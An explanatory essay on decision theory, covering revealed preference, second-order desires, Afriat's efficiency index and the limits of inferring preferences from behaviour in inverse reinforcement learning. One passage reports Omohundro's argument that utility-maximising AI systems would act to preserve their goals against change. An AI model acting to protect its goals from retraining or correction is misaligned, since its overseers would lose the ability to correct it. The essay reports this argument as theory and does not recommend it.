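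We also risk explaining every failure away. A loyal friend could always say that the woman would write if she had more sleep, a quieter flat or a better desk. Taylor answers that a claim about values belongs to a larger model of how people think and act, and that the whole model has to be good. This favours modest changes whose effects we can check. Taylor doubts that we can work out what a vastly better-informed person would want, or use those wants to predict what people do when they learn a little more but still have ordinary limits on their thinking.

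The friend could therefore look at evenings that differed from the usual ones. If the woman wrote happily during a week's holiday, or whenever another writer came round to work beside her, her nights in front of the television are better evidence of tiredness or habit than of indifference to the novel. But suppose she has had plenty of free, restful evenings, knows from experience that half an hour is enough to make progress, and still hasn't opened the file in years. Then the friend has good evidence that her desire to write is much weaker than she says, but no evidence that it would be irrational for her to start tonight.

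## Agents that are indifferent to their own preferences

Suppose the woman hears her friend's evidence and answers, "My choices show that I prefer television, and I do not care what they show." She might mean that the two ways of spending an evening are equally good, or that she cannot compare them. She might mean that she cares about novels and rest but not about satisfying her preferences as such, or that she doesn't mind which preferences she has. Of these four attitudes, only being unable to compare the options prevents her from being a utility maximiser.

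### Four ways of not caring

If a person ranks the options equally, her utility function gives them the same number, and she maximises it whichever she chooses. Choosing television on nine evenings does not rule out indifference, because an indifferent person may pick the same option every time.

Indifference means ranking two options equally, which is different from being unable to tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but she prefers the first cup to the last. If a utility function gave every cup the same number as its neighbour, all thousand would have the same number, which would contradict that preference. The function must therefore give different numbers to at least one pair of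 neighbouring cups, even though they taste the same to her.

If she has no ranking of writing and television, no single utility function fits her, because it would have to give them either equal numbers, which represent indifference, or unequal numbers, which represent a preference. A modeller can instead use several functions and say that she ranks one option above another only when every function gives it a higher number.

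| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 6 | 4 |
| Writing with a biscuit | 7 | 5 |
| Television | 4 | 6 |

Both functions rank writing with a biscuit above writing without one, but only one ranks it above television. So a small bonus such as a biscuit, which would decide the matter for an indifferent person, leaves this person still undecided.

The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes three kinds of gap in a ranking. Some gaps have only one solution, which the person would find with more thought or information. Others could close in several ways, and nothing about her yet determines which. The rest cannot close at all, because she has no way to weigh the options' advantages against each other. A gap may also do no harm. Someone choosing among five things who knows which she likes best has no need to rank the other four. (Whether gaps can lead to avoidable losses was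 the issue with Dana's jobs.)

Third, the woman may mean that she cares about outcomes but not about satisfying preferences as such. Suppose she assigns a utility of 10 to a finished chapter and 6 to a restful evening. She assigns these numbers to the outcomes, not to her preferences or to the satisfaction of getting what she prefers, so she can maximise her utility perfectly while placing no value on having her preferences satisfied.

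Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment, quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), gives a more serious example. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy. If the knowledge doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. The committed person wants the torture to end, so a hypnotist who offered to stop her minding about it would not be offering anything she wants.

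We could add a term for satisfaction to the woman's utility function, say 3 extra points for whichever option she ranks first. The chapter would then score 13 and the restful evening 6, and she would choose as before. We therefore cannot tell from her choices between ordinary options whether her utility function includes the term.

To model someone who does not care which preferences she has, we must describe each outcome by both what happens and which preferences she has when it happens. She is indifferent to her preferences in themselves if changing only those preferences never changes how much she values an outcome. But she may still object to a change in her preferences, because with different preferences she would do different things.

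### When an agent breaks its own pattern

Someone who does not care what her choices show may well choose differently later. Suppose the woman has the same options each night, and she watches television from Monday to Wednesday but writes on Thursday. A modeller who had given television a 2 and writing a 1 can respond in three ways.

| Response | Numbers for Monday to Wednesday | Numbers for Thursday | Forecast for Friday |
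|---|---|---|---|
| Infer a new preference | Television 2, writing 1 | Television 1, writing 2 | Writing |
| Call Thursday an error | Television 2, writing 1 | Television 2, writing 1 | Television |
| Give up the representation | None | None | None |

He could also infer that she was indifferent all week, which fits every evening but gives no forecast.

Sen noted that when time passes between two conflicting choices, it is hard to tell an inconsistency from a change of taste. He also thought that single choices are the wrong units of analysis because people love variety. The woman may have wanted a week with three evenings of television and one of writing.

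If the modeller guesses how often she makes errors, he can compare some of these explanations. In her original ten evenings, she watched television on the first nine and wrote on the last. If she prefers television but errs on one evening in ten, the probability of exactly that sequence is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 3.9 per cent. If she is indifferent and tosses a coin each night, it is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1 per cent. The ten evenings therefore favour error over coin-tossing by about forty to one. The four evenings from Monday to Thursday hardly favour either, since the probabilities are 7.3 and 6.3 per cent. A change of taste fits both sequences perfectly, but only because the modeller chose the timing of the change to fit them. That explanation becomes more credible if she keeps writing.

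An "error" here is only a departure from the numbers that the modeller assigned, and nothing about Thursday shows that the woman reasoned badly.

Some theorists infer a new preference instead. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) considers someone who plans to stream one episode of a show during a coffee break but, after watching it, prefers to watch another. The paper treats this as a temporary shift in preference. The puzzle is that she seems to do better by her own standards if she resists, even though resisting would then go against her preference.

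*Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* distinguishes two ways to model such shifts. A person may have several conflicting motives or roles and switch between the preferences that go with them, or she may have a single preference that changes with experience. The same choices could fit either model. The paper connects both with people's ability to form preferences about their own preferences, since a person may or may not identify with each motive or change.

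### The pill

Suppose a drinker values coffee at 10 and tea at 6, and can have either for free. Someone offers her a pill that would swap these values, so that she would always choose tea. She has to decide using her current values, by which the coffee she will drink without the pill is worth 10 and the tea she will drink with it is worth 6. She therefore refuses the pill unless it comes with something worth more than 4 to her. She places no value on her preferences themselves, and refuses only because changing them would change what she drinks.

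A second drinker cares only about satisfying whatever preference he has at the time. He will drink coffee if he skips the pill and tea if he takes it, and either way he will value the drink at 10 when he has it. He is therefore indifferent to taking the pill.

The two drinkers also differ when the café has run out of coffee.

| | Cares about the drinks: no pill | Cares about the drinks: pill | Cares about satisfaction: no pill | Cares about satisfaction: pill |
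|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and tea available | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Only tea available | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

If there is only tea, the pill makes no difference to the first drinker, who will have tea anyway. The second drinker is eager to take it, and would be even more eager to take a pill that made him value tap water at 100.

So a person who cares only about satisfying his preferences is willing to exchange them for others, while a person who places no value on her preferences as such has good reason to keep them. It is also hard to be completely indifferent about which preferences one will have. If the first drinker did not mind whether she took the pill, she could not care whether she drank coffee or tea afterwards.

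The second drinker's score is valid only if a 10 before the pill means the same as a 10 after it, and ordinal utility does not allow that comparison. The first drinker's refusal does not depend on the comparison, because she only needs to rank coffee above tea now.

Her refusal depends on what she values about coffee. If she drinks it only for pleasure, we should have assigned the numbers to pleasures instead of drinks. The pill would then move the pleasure from coffee to tea, and she would lose nothing by taking it. Refusing makes more sense when the person wants something besides a pleasant experience. A pill that made the woman permanently content with television would leave her novel unfinished, which counts against taking the pill if she values the novel.

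The same reasoning applies to any set of options. An agent's present ranking leads her to choose the option she now ranks highest, and a different ranking can't lead her to one she now ranks higher. So if a ranking matters to her only because of the choices it leads to, she can never see another ranking as better than her own.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applied this reasoning to AI systems that maximise a utility function. He argued that they would generally act to preserve it, because a different function would lead them to pursue something else. In his example, an arsonist might give a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. He mentioned three exceptions: storing the function might take up valuable space, a function that values retaliation even when it harms the agent might deter enemies who know about it, and a function could refer to itself, for example by valuing the time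 during which the stored function is zero. In each case, the function matters for a reason other than the choices it leads to.

An agent that protects its values in this way can still have reason to seek information. Margaret had good reason to read the newspaper, even though its report of an E. coli outbreak ended her preference for strawberry ice cream. She wanted ice cream that tasted good and would not make her ill, and the news helped her get it. The pill, by contrast, gives the coffee drinker no information about coffee or tea.

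### Frankfurt's wanton

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that someone who does not care which of his desires moves him to act lacks something essential to being a person. In a 1971 essay, he distinguished first-order desires, for things such as coffee or heroin, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. He used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Not every second-order desire is a volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug, to understand her patients better, without wanting the craving to make her take it.

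Frankfurt called a creature with no second-order volitions a "wanton". He compared two addicts who each crave a drug but want to abstain. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain, while the wanton does not care which desire he acts on. *Frankfurt's Theory* adds that an addict can be a wanton to a limited extent, by forming no second-order volitions about his addiction.

A wanton can be very good at reasoning about how to get what he wants. He can therefore maximise a utility function as well as anyone, and the pill argument applies to him. He has no attachment to his craving, but if he ranks taking the drug above abstaining, he will refuse a pill that would make him abstain, because he wants the drug.

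In Frankfurt's view, a wanton lacks freedom of the will, which is the freedom to have the will one wants. *Frankfurt's Theory* distinguishes this from freedom of action, the freedom to act without physical restraint or coercion, which a wanton may have in full. Lacking second-order volitions does not make a wanton's choices inconsistent, so a decision theorist who requires only consistency has no reason to object to that lack.

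The woman can ignore what her choices reveal and still care very much about acting on her desire to write tonight, so ignoring it does not by itself make her a wanton. She would be a wanton about her evenings if she wanted both to write and to watch television and did not care which desire she acted on.

Philosophers also disagree about how much second-order desires matter. *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe 2024) begins with Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she did not. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. Her second-order desire to be rid of it could explain this, but Knobe rejects that explanation, as the title indicates. Huckleberry Finn also seems to count against it, since he disapproves of feelings that most readers admire in him.

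### Ranking preferences

Richard Jeffrey brought Frankfurt's idea into decision theory in *Preference among Preferences* (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974). In Jeffrey's theory, people rank propositions, such as "I smoke tonight". Since "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is also a proposition, people can rank it too. A smoker may therefore prefer smoking to abstaining but also prefer to have the opposite preference. She does not contradict herself, because the first preference is about smoking and the second is about which preference to have.

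But the pill argument makes her second preference puzzling. If she prefers smoking to abstaining, and the only effect of the opposite preference would be to make her abstain, she should be glad to have the preference she has. If she wants to lose it, she must care about something besides whether she smokes. The following numbers describe one such smoker.

| | With the craving | Without the craving |
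|---|---|---|
| She smokes | 5 | 1 |
| She abstains | 2 | 8 |

As long as she has the craving, smoking is better for her than abstaining, by 5 to 2. A pill that removed the craving would lead her to abstain and raise her score from 5 to 8, so she would gladly take it. For someone who did not care about the craving in itself, the two columns would be the same. If smoking scored 5 and abstaining 2 in both, the pill would lower that person's score from 5 to 2 by leading them to abstain.

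Sen had proposed a more elaborate structure at a conference in 1972: a "meta-ranking", which ranks the possible rankings of a set of actions. Three actions can be ranked in six ways without ties, and four in twenty-four, so a full meta-ranking soon becomes very long. Sen allowed it to be incomplete.

Sen wanted more structure than Harsanyi had provided. Harsanyi gave each person an "ethical" ranking, based on impersonal considerations, and a "subjective" one. As *Amartya Sen's commitments* points out, this does not settle what the person should do when the two conflict. It also leaves no room for rankings that are better than one and worse than the other.

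Sen illustrated his proposal with four rankings of the same actions, which someone might order like this, from best to worst:

1. the most moral ranking
2. the ranking that fits the person's actual choices
3. a ranking by her own welfare, including how she feels about other people's lives
4. a ranking by her own welfare without those feelings

Someone who accepts this order thinks the person falls short of morality but behaves better than she would if she pursued her own welfare. Besides moral judgments, meta-rankings can represent political priorities or the tastes a person would like to have, as when someone says, "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more."

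### Fitting everything into one utility function

Suppose a diner who wishes her tastes were different gives lamb 10 for taste and a vegetarian dish 6. She adds 5 to the vegetarian dish because she thinks eating it is right, so it scores 11 and she orders it. Another diner has no principles about food and gives lamb 10 and the vegetarian dish 11 for taste alone. Both diners have the same utility function over these meals, although only the first wants her tastes to change.

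We can represent the difference between the two diners by including their tastes in the outcomes. The first would welcome a pill that made vegetables delicious, while the second doesn't need one. The smoker's four numbers also form a single utility function that covers both smoking and the craving. As long as someone's ranking of these fuller outcomes meets the usual conditions, one function can represent both first-order and second-order preferences.

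Finding the numbers is harder. Choices from ordinary menus do not distinguish the two diners, and no pill exists that makes vegetables delicious. Sen thought evidence of commitment could not come from choices alone and would have to include introspection and discussion.

Some economists have tried to stay closer to behaviour. *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2011) explores alternatives to the usual axiom of revealed preference as part of a formal treatment of Sen's critique. *Preference over preferences* defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one held it. This definition gives economists something to observe, but it does not fit the smoker, who wants to lose her craving. She could behave like someone who prefers abstaining by going without a cigarette while still craving one, an outcome worth only 2 to her.

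*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* treats observed choices as compromises between what people want to get and how they want to choose. It warns that policies based only on those choices may leave people worse off. The first diner's order is such a compromise, so a restaurant would be wrong to conclude from it that she dislikes lamb.

A single function also leaves out the authority the first diner may give to her principle. In her total, the principle is worth 5 points. If a better chef raises the lamb's score to 12, the function ranks it first, by 12 to 11, as if she had just found a tastier dish. We could rank meals by principle first and use taste only to break ties, but then no lamb could be good enough for her to break her principle, and few people are that strict. Frankfurt's unwilling addict raises a similar difficulty. If his craving outweighs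 everything else, the function ranks taking the drug as his best option, whereas he would say the craving had defeated him.

The philosopher Gary Watson doubted that second-order desires have any special authority. In a 1975 reply to Frankfurt, he argued that they are simply more desires added to the conflict. The woman might wish she could stop wanting to write, because wanting it spoils her evenings in front of the television. This second-order desire favors television, and it may come only from laziness. Watson seems right that being about another desire does not give it priority. Whether she should act on it depends on what she values or on whether the novel is worth writing, and Hubin and Parfit disagree about which.

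## Modelling humans as utility maximisers

A utility function can represent a great deal, including a smoker's wish to lose her craving. But people who describe humans as utility maximisers may be making any of three claims:

1. Some utility function fits a person's choices.
2. A simple utility function predicts her choices well.
3. She ought to choose whatever her utility function ranks highest.

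Saying that a utility function fits someone's choices tells us almost nothing unless we limit which functions are allowed. A function that gives every option the same number fits all possible choices. Even if we exclude that function, we can use one that gives 1 to whatever the woman does each evening and 0 to whatever else she could have done. It fits her past evenings perfectly, but we can't use it to predict what she will do on the next one.

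The claim about prediction has more content, because forecasts can fail. But even accurate forecasts do not show what someone ought to do. Suppose a gambler sees a run of heads and bets on tails, although a bet on heads would pay better. An economist could predict her bets with a utility function that assigns extra value to betting against a run. If she only wants money, she is making a mistake, and the accurate prediction gives her no reason to repeat it.

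Engineers can also infer a person's preferences so that a machine can imitate that person. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that these preferences need not match the person's true intentions, as long as they help with the imitation.

### How economists test for consistency

Economists usually require that the utility function rise with every good, so that the claim about fit has some content. Afriat showed that such a function fits someone's purchases if and only if her revealed preferences never form a cycle in which she at least once chose a bundle over a cheaper one. Economists call this condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

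Unlike WARP, GARP allows a shopper to be indifferent between bundles. The shopper who each day bought more of whichever food was more expensive still violates it. But GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so she would also have failed if the other day's bundle had been only a penny cheaper than the one she bought.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how far someone's choices depart from utility maximisation. It is the largest fraction by which we can multiply all their budgets without leaving a contradiction between their choices. On each day the shopper spent 10 and could have bought the other day's bundle for 8, so her index is 0.8.

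| Share of each budget we count | Amount | Other day's bundle, at a cost of 8 | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | Affordable, with 2 left over | Yes |
| 90% | 9 | Affordable, with 1 left over | Yes |
| 80% | 8 | Exactly affordable | No, because she may be indifferent |
| 70% | 7 | Too expensive | No |

Her index is therefore 0.8. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) calls the index by far the most widely used measure of its kind and interprets it in terms of wasted money. On that interpretation, it is as if she wasted a fifth of her budget.

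However, she may have wasted nothing. Her index would still be 0.8 if she had stopped liking beans on Monday night. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, explain that waste and a change of taste account for such violations equally well. They prefer the waste interpretation because economists can observe costs but not preferences. That is a good reason to use the index, but not evidence that shoppers are wasting money.

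A perfect score also doesn't show that someone is thrifty. Crawford and Pless give the example of a consumer who buys two units of each of two foods when both cost 2, and one unit of each when both cost 1. Her choices satisfy GARP, even though she could have saved money by buying the larger amount when prices were low. She may have bought more when prices were high because she was cooking for Thanksgiving.

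### What people score

In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain in the summer of 2021. Each customer decided 22 times how to divide 100 tokens between two accounts. A token was worth a different amount of cash in each account, and only one account, chosen at random, would pay out. A cautious person would put some tokens in both accounts, while someone who cared only about the average payment would put them all in the account with the better rate.

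The average index was 0.941, and 28.2 per cent of participants made no inconsistent choices. This was much better than chance, since only 1.5 per cent of simulated participants who chose at random scored above 0.9. Earlier experiments with similar tasks produced averages between 0.881 and 0.979.

Chen and colleagues also had two years of supermarket records for the same people. They totalled each person's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables and found an average index of 0.946, almost the same as in the experiment. Yet the two sets of scores were uncorrelated, so people who were consistent with tokens were no more likely to be consistent with groceries.

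In a second experiment, 302 other customers divided tokens between two accounts (the risk task), money between themselves and a stranger, and a food budget between ham and tomatoes. This time the consistency scores were correlated, at 0.41 between risk and sharing, 0.31 between risk and food, and 0.25 between sharing and food. If consistency is a skill, it seems to be partly specific to the setting.

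The similar average scores also mean different things for tokens and groceries. Chen and colleagues kept each person's budgets but shuffled how she had divided them. They counted her as an approximate utility maximiser if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled versions beat her real score. About 77 per cent of people passed with tokens, but only 23 per cent with groceries. Someone who spends about the same share of her food budget on meat every month will presumably score well in almost any order, whether or not she pays attention to prices.

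Someone following a simple habit can even get a perfect score. If a shopper always spends half her money on rice and half on beans, her purchases maximise the kilos of rice multiplied by the kilos of beans. She may not care about that figure and may split her money evenly just because it is easy. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people whose choices looked like utility maximisation were often using rules of thumb.

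A high score may also reflect a lack of data. In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) compare a hypothetical consumer whose ten shopping trips contain no inconsistency with a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. They prove that, if purchases change smoothly with prices and the prices vary at random, enough observations will expose any consumer who is far from rational. But the number needed depends on how sharply her purchases respond to prices, which economists may not know.

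*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, had an average consistency score above 0.997 on budget tasks about risk, time, sharing and food, higher than people had scored in comparable experiments. This consistency does not show that the model wanted anything.

Low scores also need careful interpretation. Crawford and Pless studied 1,664 Danish households that scanned the barcodes of everything they bought in 2015. The average score on the index was 0.508, and they conclude that households appear to waste almost half of their day-to-day budgets. Two earlier studies of grocery purchases had found averages of 0.97 and 0.99. Crawford and Pless attribute most of the difference to having about five times as many observations per household, because the earlier studies had combined purchases by month.

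One weakness of their method is that about 98 per cent of the prices were missing, because a household buys only a few products on any day. They replaced each missing price with one drawn at random from the prices recorded for the same product, and averaged the results of 1,000 such draws.

Daily data also make ordinary restocking look inconsistent. Suppose someone buys paper towels for 5 on Monday, when soap costs 4, and buys soap for 5 on Tuesday, when paper towels cost 4. Her index is 0.8, although she may only have bought what she had run out of. Crawford and Pless say that the index allows for such purchases because shoppers may aim for different levels of utility on different days. But the contradiction remains, because her purchases still reveal that she prefers each item to the other.

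They also argue that the index is not an artefact of the data, because shoppers who reported stress or worry had higher scores and an artefact would not be related to people's feelings. This suggests that the index reflects something about the shoppers, but it doesn't show that the rest of them are wasting half their money.

### Many minds behind the same behaviour

When no ranking fits all of someone's choices, we might look for the one that comes closest. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester propose counting, for each choice, how many available options a ranking places above the one chosen. The best ranking has the lowest average count. For the woman's ten evenings, ranking television first gives an average of 0.1, because it counts one evening as a mistake. Ranking writing first gives 0.9, so by their method she prefers television.

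Apesteguia and Ballester show that this method recovers a person's true ranking under many models of how people make mistakes, provided the mistakes are not too common. If the woman prefers to write but gives in to tiredness on nine evenings out of ten, the method ranks not writing above writing. To infer her preferences from her choices, we need to know how often and in what way she fails to act on her preferences.

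Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we cannot learn this from behaviour alone. They work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which computer scientists try to infer people's goals from their actions. They describe a person as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns rewards into actions and includes all of the person's biases. Here are four pairs of planner and reward function that fit an evening of television after a tiring day.

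| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Television 1, writing 0 | She takes the option with the highest number |
| Writing 1, television 0 | She takes the option with the lowest number |
| Everything 0 | She watches television whatever the numbers are |
| Writing 1, television 0 | She takes the highest number unless she is tired |

Every reward function fits everything she does, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces her behaviour. More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation, real or hypothetical. This includes what she would say, since saying that she wants to write is something she does.

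Many of these pairs are ridiculous, and scientists usually discard ridiculous theories by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose we have a program for the sensible pair, in which the woman wants to write but tiredness stops her.

1. We can compute her behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes only a little extra code.
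2. Given her behaviour, a little more code gives us a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. We can pair this with a planner that takes the highest number.
3. So the program for this empty theory is never much longer than the program for the sensible one.

Reversing the signs in both components gives a model of a woman who hates writing and is bad at avoiding what she hates. This model takes about as much code as one of a woman who loves writing and is bad at getting what she loves.

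The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict it to languages in which these operations are short. They also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complicated than the empty ones, because it has to specify each of a person's biases. For example, experimenters have found that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine.

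Their result is much stronger than the familiar point that utility functions can differ in scale. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an observer who can assume that an agent always chooses perfectly, and can control the agent's circumstances, can remove all the ambiguity except harmless differences in scale. More serious ambiguity arises when the agent makes mistakes.

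Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents like the woman who plans on Sunday to write on Wednesday and then changes her mind. They show that even if we know what kind of agent we are observing, its behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best course of action for it.

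We might do better by looking inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been playing as if his is even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, although she wants opposite things.

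If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This supports the functionalist view that a preference is part of the process that produces behaviour. But we would still need to know that the part of the program labelled "cards" really represented cards, and brains don't have such labels.

### Preferences that no choice could reveal

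Even if a person were perfectly rational, her choices would not reveal all of her preferences. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes someone who always avoids a painful death when she has a choice. Her choices are still consistent with her wanting, above all, for someone to impose a painful death on her.

This is possible if her utility depends on the options she had as well as on the outcome. Write u(cake, given both) for her utility from cake when she could have chosen death instead. Then suppose that

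u(cake, given both) > u(death, given both)

u(death, given only death) > u(cake, given only cake).

The first line explains why she always chooses cake. Under the second, death is better for her if she has no choice. Her choices can't test the second line, because it compares situations in which she doesn't choose. Asking her to choose between being given only death and being given only cake doesn't help, because that is itself a choice between death and cake.

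Nobody believes that people are like this. Köszegi and Rabin argue that we reject the idea because we assume that having to choose does not reverse a person's ranking, which choices cannot confirm. Economists who rely on choices to judge what is good for people already make such assumptions, so they have no principled reason to reject others that would allow for mistakes.

One of their own proposals uses bets. Suppose a fair coin has just come up heads six times, and someone can bet on the next toss. If she bets on heads and is right, she has a 55 per cent chance of winning $1. If she bets on tails and is right, she has a 45 per cent chance. If she wants the dollar equally however the coin lands, she should bet on tails only if she thinks its probability is above 55 per cent. So if she bets on tails, she reveals a false belief, presumably that tails is "due".

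Once we know about her mistake, we can learn more about her preferences. Suppose that, after six heads, she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, she asks for the reverse. If she always thinks that a change is due, she is trying to get blueberries both times. If we insist that she makes no mistakes and just likes betting on changes, we cannot tell which berries she prefers.

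The same method could show whether the woman understands herself. On Sunday, we could offer her a small prize for correctly predicting what she will do on Wednesday. If she predicts every week that she will write and then watches television, she is wrong about her own behaviour. But her predictions would not show whether she really wants to write or to watch television, since she could make the same mistake either way.

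### Whether the missing assumptions are normative

People judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. They call these assumptions "normative" and compare the gap between behaviour and preferences to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

The comparison seems only partly right. On a mentalist view, what the woman wants is a fact about her mind. If we assume that she likes a dollar equally whether a coin lands heads or tails, or that she usually means what she says, we are guessing about such facts. The guess goes beyond what her choices show, as most psychological theories do, but it doesn't imply anything about how she should act.

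If two accounts of a person agree on all the psychological facts and differ only in what they count as a mistake, we need a norm to choose between them. Joe regretted eating the cake when he looked in the mirror, but he would have regretted having to eat fruit in the cafeteria. To treat one of these regrets as showing his real preference, we need a standard for which moments count. Armstrong and Mindermann are right that people's standards vary. They cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that some people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument.

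We could use conditions such as calm reflection and full information as the standard for which preferences count. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that these conditions are themselves preferences about what one's preferences should be. Someone who feels that her true preferences emerge when she is emotional would reject a standard that counted only her calmest moments.

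Even if we settle all this and learn exactly what the woman wants, we must still assume that people ought to do what best serves their wants before we can conclude that she ought to maximise the utility function that represents hers. Hubin would accept a version of that premise, and Parfit would reject it. We could not show which of them is right by fitting or predicting her choices, however well we did it.

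### Random utility, subagents and control

If a single fixed ranking describes someone badly, there are other models to try. A random utility model keeps the idea that people maximise, but lets their utilities vary from one occasion to the next. In a common version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the power of its utility. For the woman's evenings, this gives

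probability of television = e^u(television) ÷ (e^u(television) + e^u(writing)).

A 90 per cent probability of choosing television implies that its utility is about 2.2 higher than writing's. The size of this gap is now meaningful because it determines how often she makes each choice.

Random utility models rule out some patterns of choice, at least if adding an option leaves her utilities for the others unchanged. Suppose we add housework to her options of writing and television. On any evening when writing has the highest utility of the three, it also has a higher utility than television, so adding housework can't make her write more often. Dziewulski and colleagues list several studies that test random utility with data on budgets.

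These models handle occasional lapses well but regular ones badly. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated mistakes mislead anyone who assumes that people's errors are random. If tiredness regularly keeps the woman from writing, someone using such a model will conclude that she prefers television to writing.

Subagent models treat a person as a group whose members want different things. Suppose one part of the woman wants rest and another wants a novel, and each can veto a change of activity. She then leaves the television on if it is already on, and keeps writing if her laptop is already open. A small bonus for switching will not make her switch in either case. This model explains why her evenings depend on how they start, which a ranking of writing and television cannot explain.

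But a modeller who is free to invent parts and rules can explain anything. He also has to decide which part's wishes count. Apesteguia and Ballester discuss Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman's proposal to explain choices by conflicting selves and judge the person's welfare by the same rule that combines those selves. In practice, this gives the same ranking as Bernheim and Rangel's approach. The woman has sometimes chosen television over writing and sometimes the reverse, so neither approach ranks the two activities, whereas Apesteguia and Ballester's own method puts television first.

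Control models don't rank activities. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room gets too cold and off when it is warm enough, without searching for the best temperature. People may similarly ignore hunger, tiredness or an untidy kitchen until it reaches a limit. Suppose the woman's unease about her novel rises by one point every evening that she doesn't write. When it reaches nine she writes, and it falls back to zero. She will then watch television for nine evenings and write on the tenth, as she did.

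All these models can account for her ten evenings, but they lead us to expect different things from the next ten.

| Model | Why she wrote on the tenth evening | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|
| Random utility | Writing happened to have the higher utility | About one evening of writing in ten, on any night |
| Subagents with vetoes | Her laptop was already open | Writing whenever she starts the evening at her desk |
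| Control | Her unease reached its limit | Writing on the twentieth evening |

We could turn the control model into a utility function by assigning a high value to every evening when her unease stays below the limit, and a few extra points to television. So we can't support the control model by arguing that no utility function fits her choices. The model is worth having if it makes better forecasts with fewer assumptions. For example, the control model implies that if a friend's help with a chapter reduced her unease by four points, she would put off writing for four more evenings.

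### When a maximising model is the best tool

A maximising model works best when people know their options, care about the same few things throughout and can easily compare what they would get. The token experiment met these conditions, and most participants passed the shuffling test. Monthly grocery shopping meets them less well, because people's needs change and they don't look at every price.

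The model is also useful for predicting what people will do in new circumstances. The rule that the woman will do whatever she did the night before is right on eight of the nine evenings from the second to the tenth, and so is a utility function that ranks television first. The function is no better than the rule as long as her circumstances stay the same. But if her employer moved her to a four-day week, a record of her habits would not show what she would do with the extra day off, whereas a function that gives separate values to rest, progress and money might.

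Armstrong and Mindermann give this advantage as a reason to infer people's rewards instead of copying their behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes a similar argument, that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour, and reports that engineers have used such functions to guide self-driving cars on unfamiliar roads. That is good evidence for the claim about prediction. To get the same kind of evidence about the woman, we would have to fit a reward function to some of her evenings and test it on others, preferably evenings when she is more or less tired or has different options.

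She can also use a maximising model to plan her own week. She might give numbers to a finished chapter, a restful evening and a good night's sleep, and see which plan has the highest total. The numbers would come from her judgement instead of a record of her evenings. If the plan with the highest total was seven nights of television and this struck her as wrong, she could conclude that she had undervalued the chapter.
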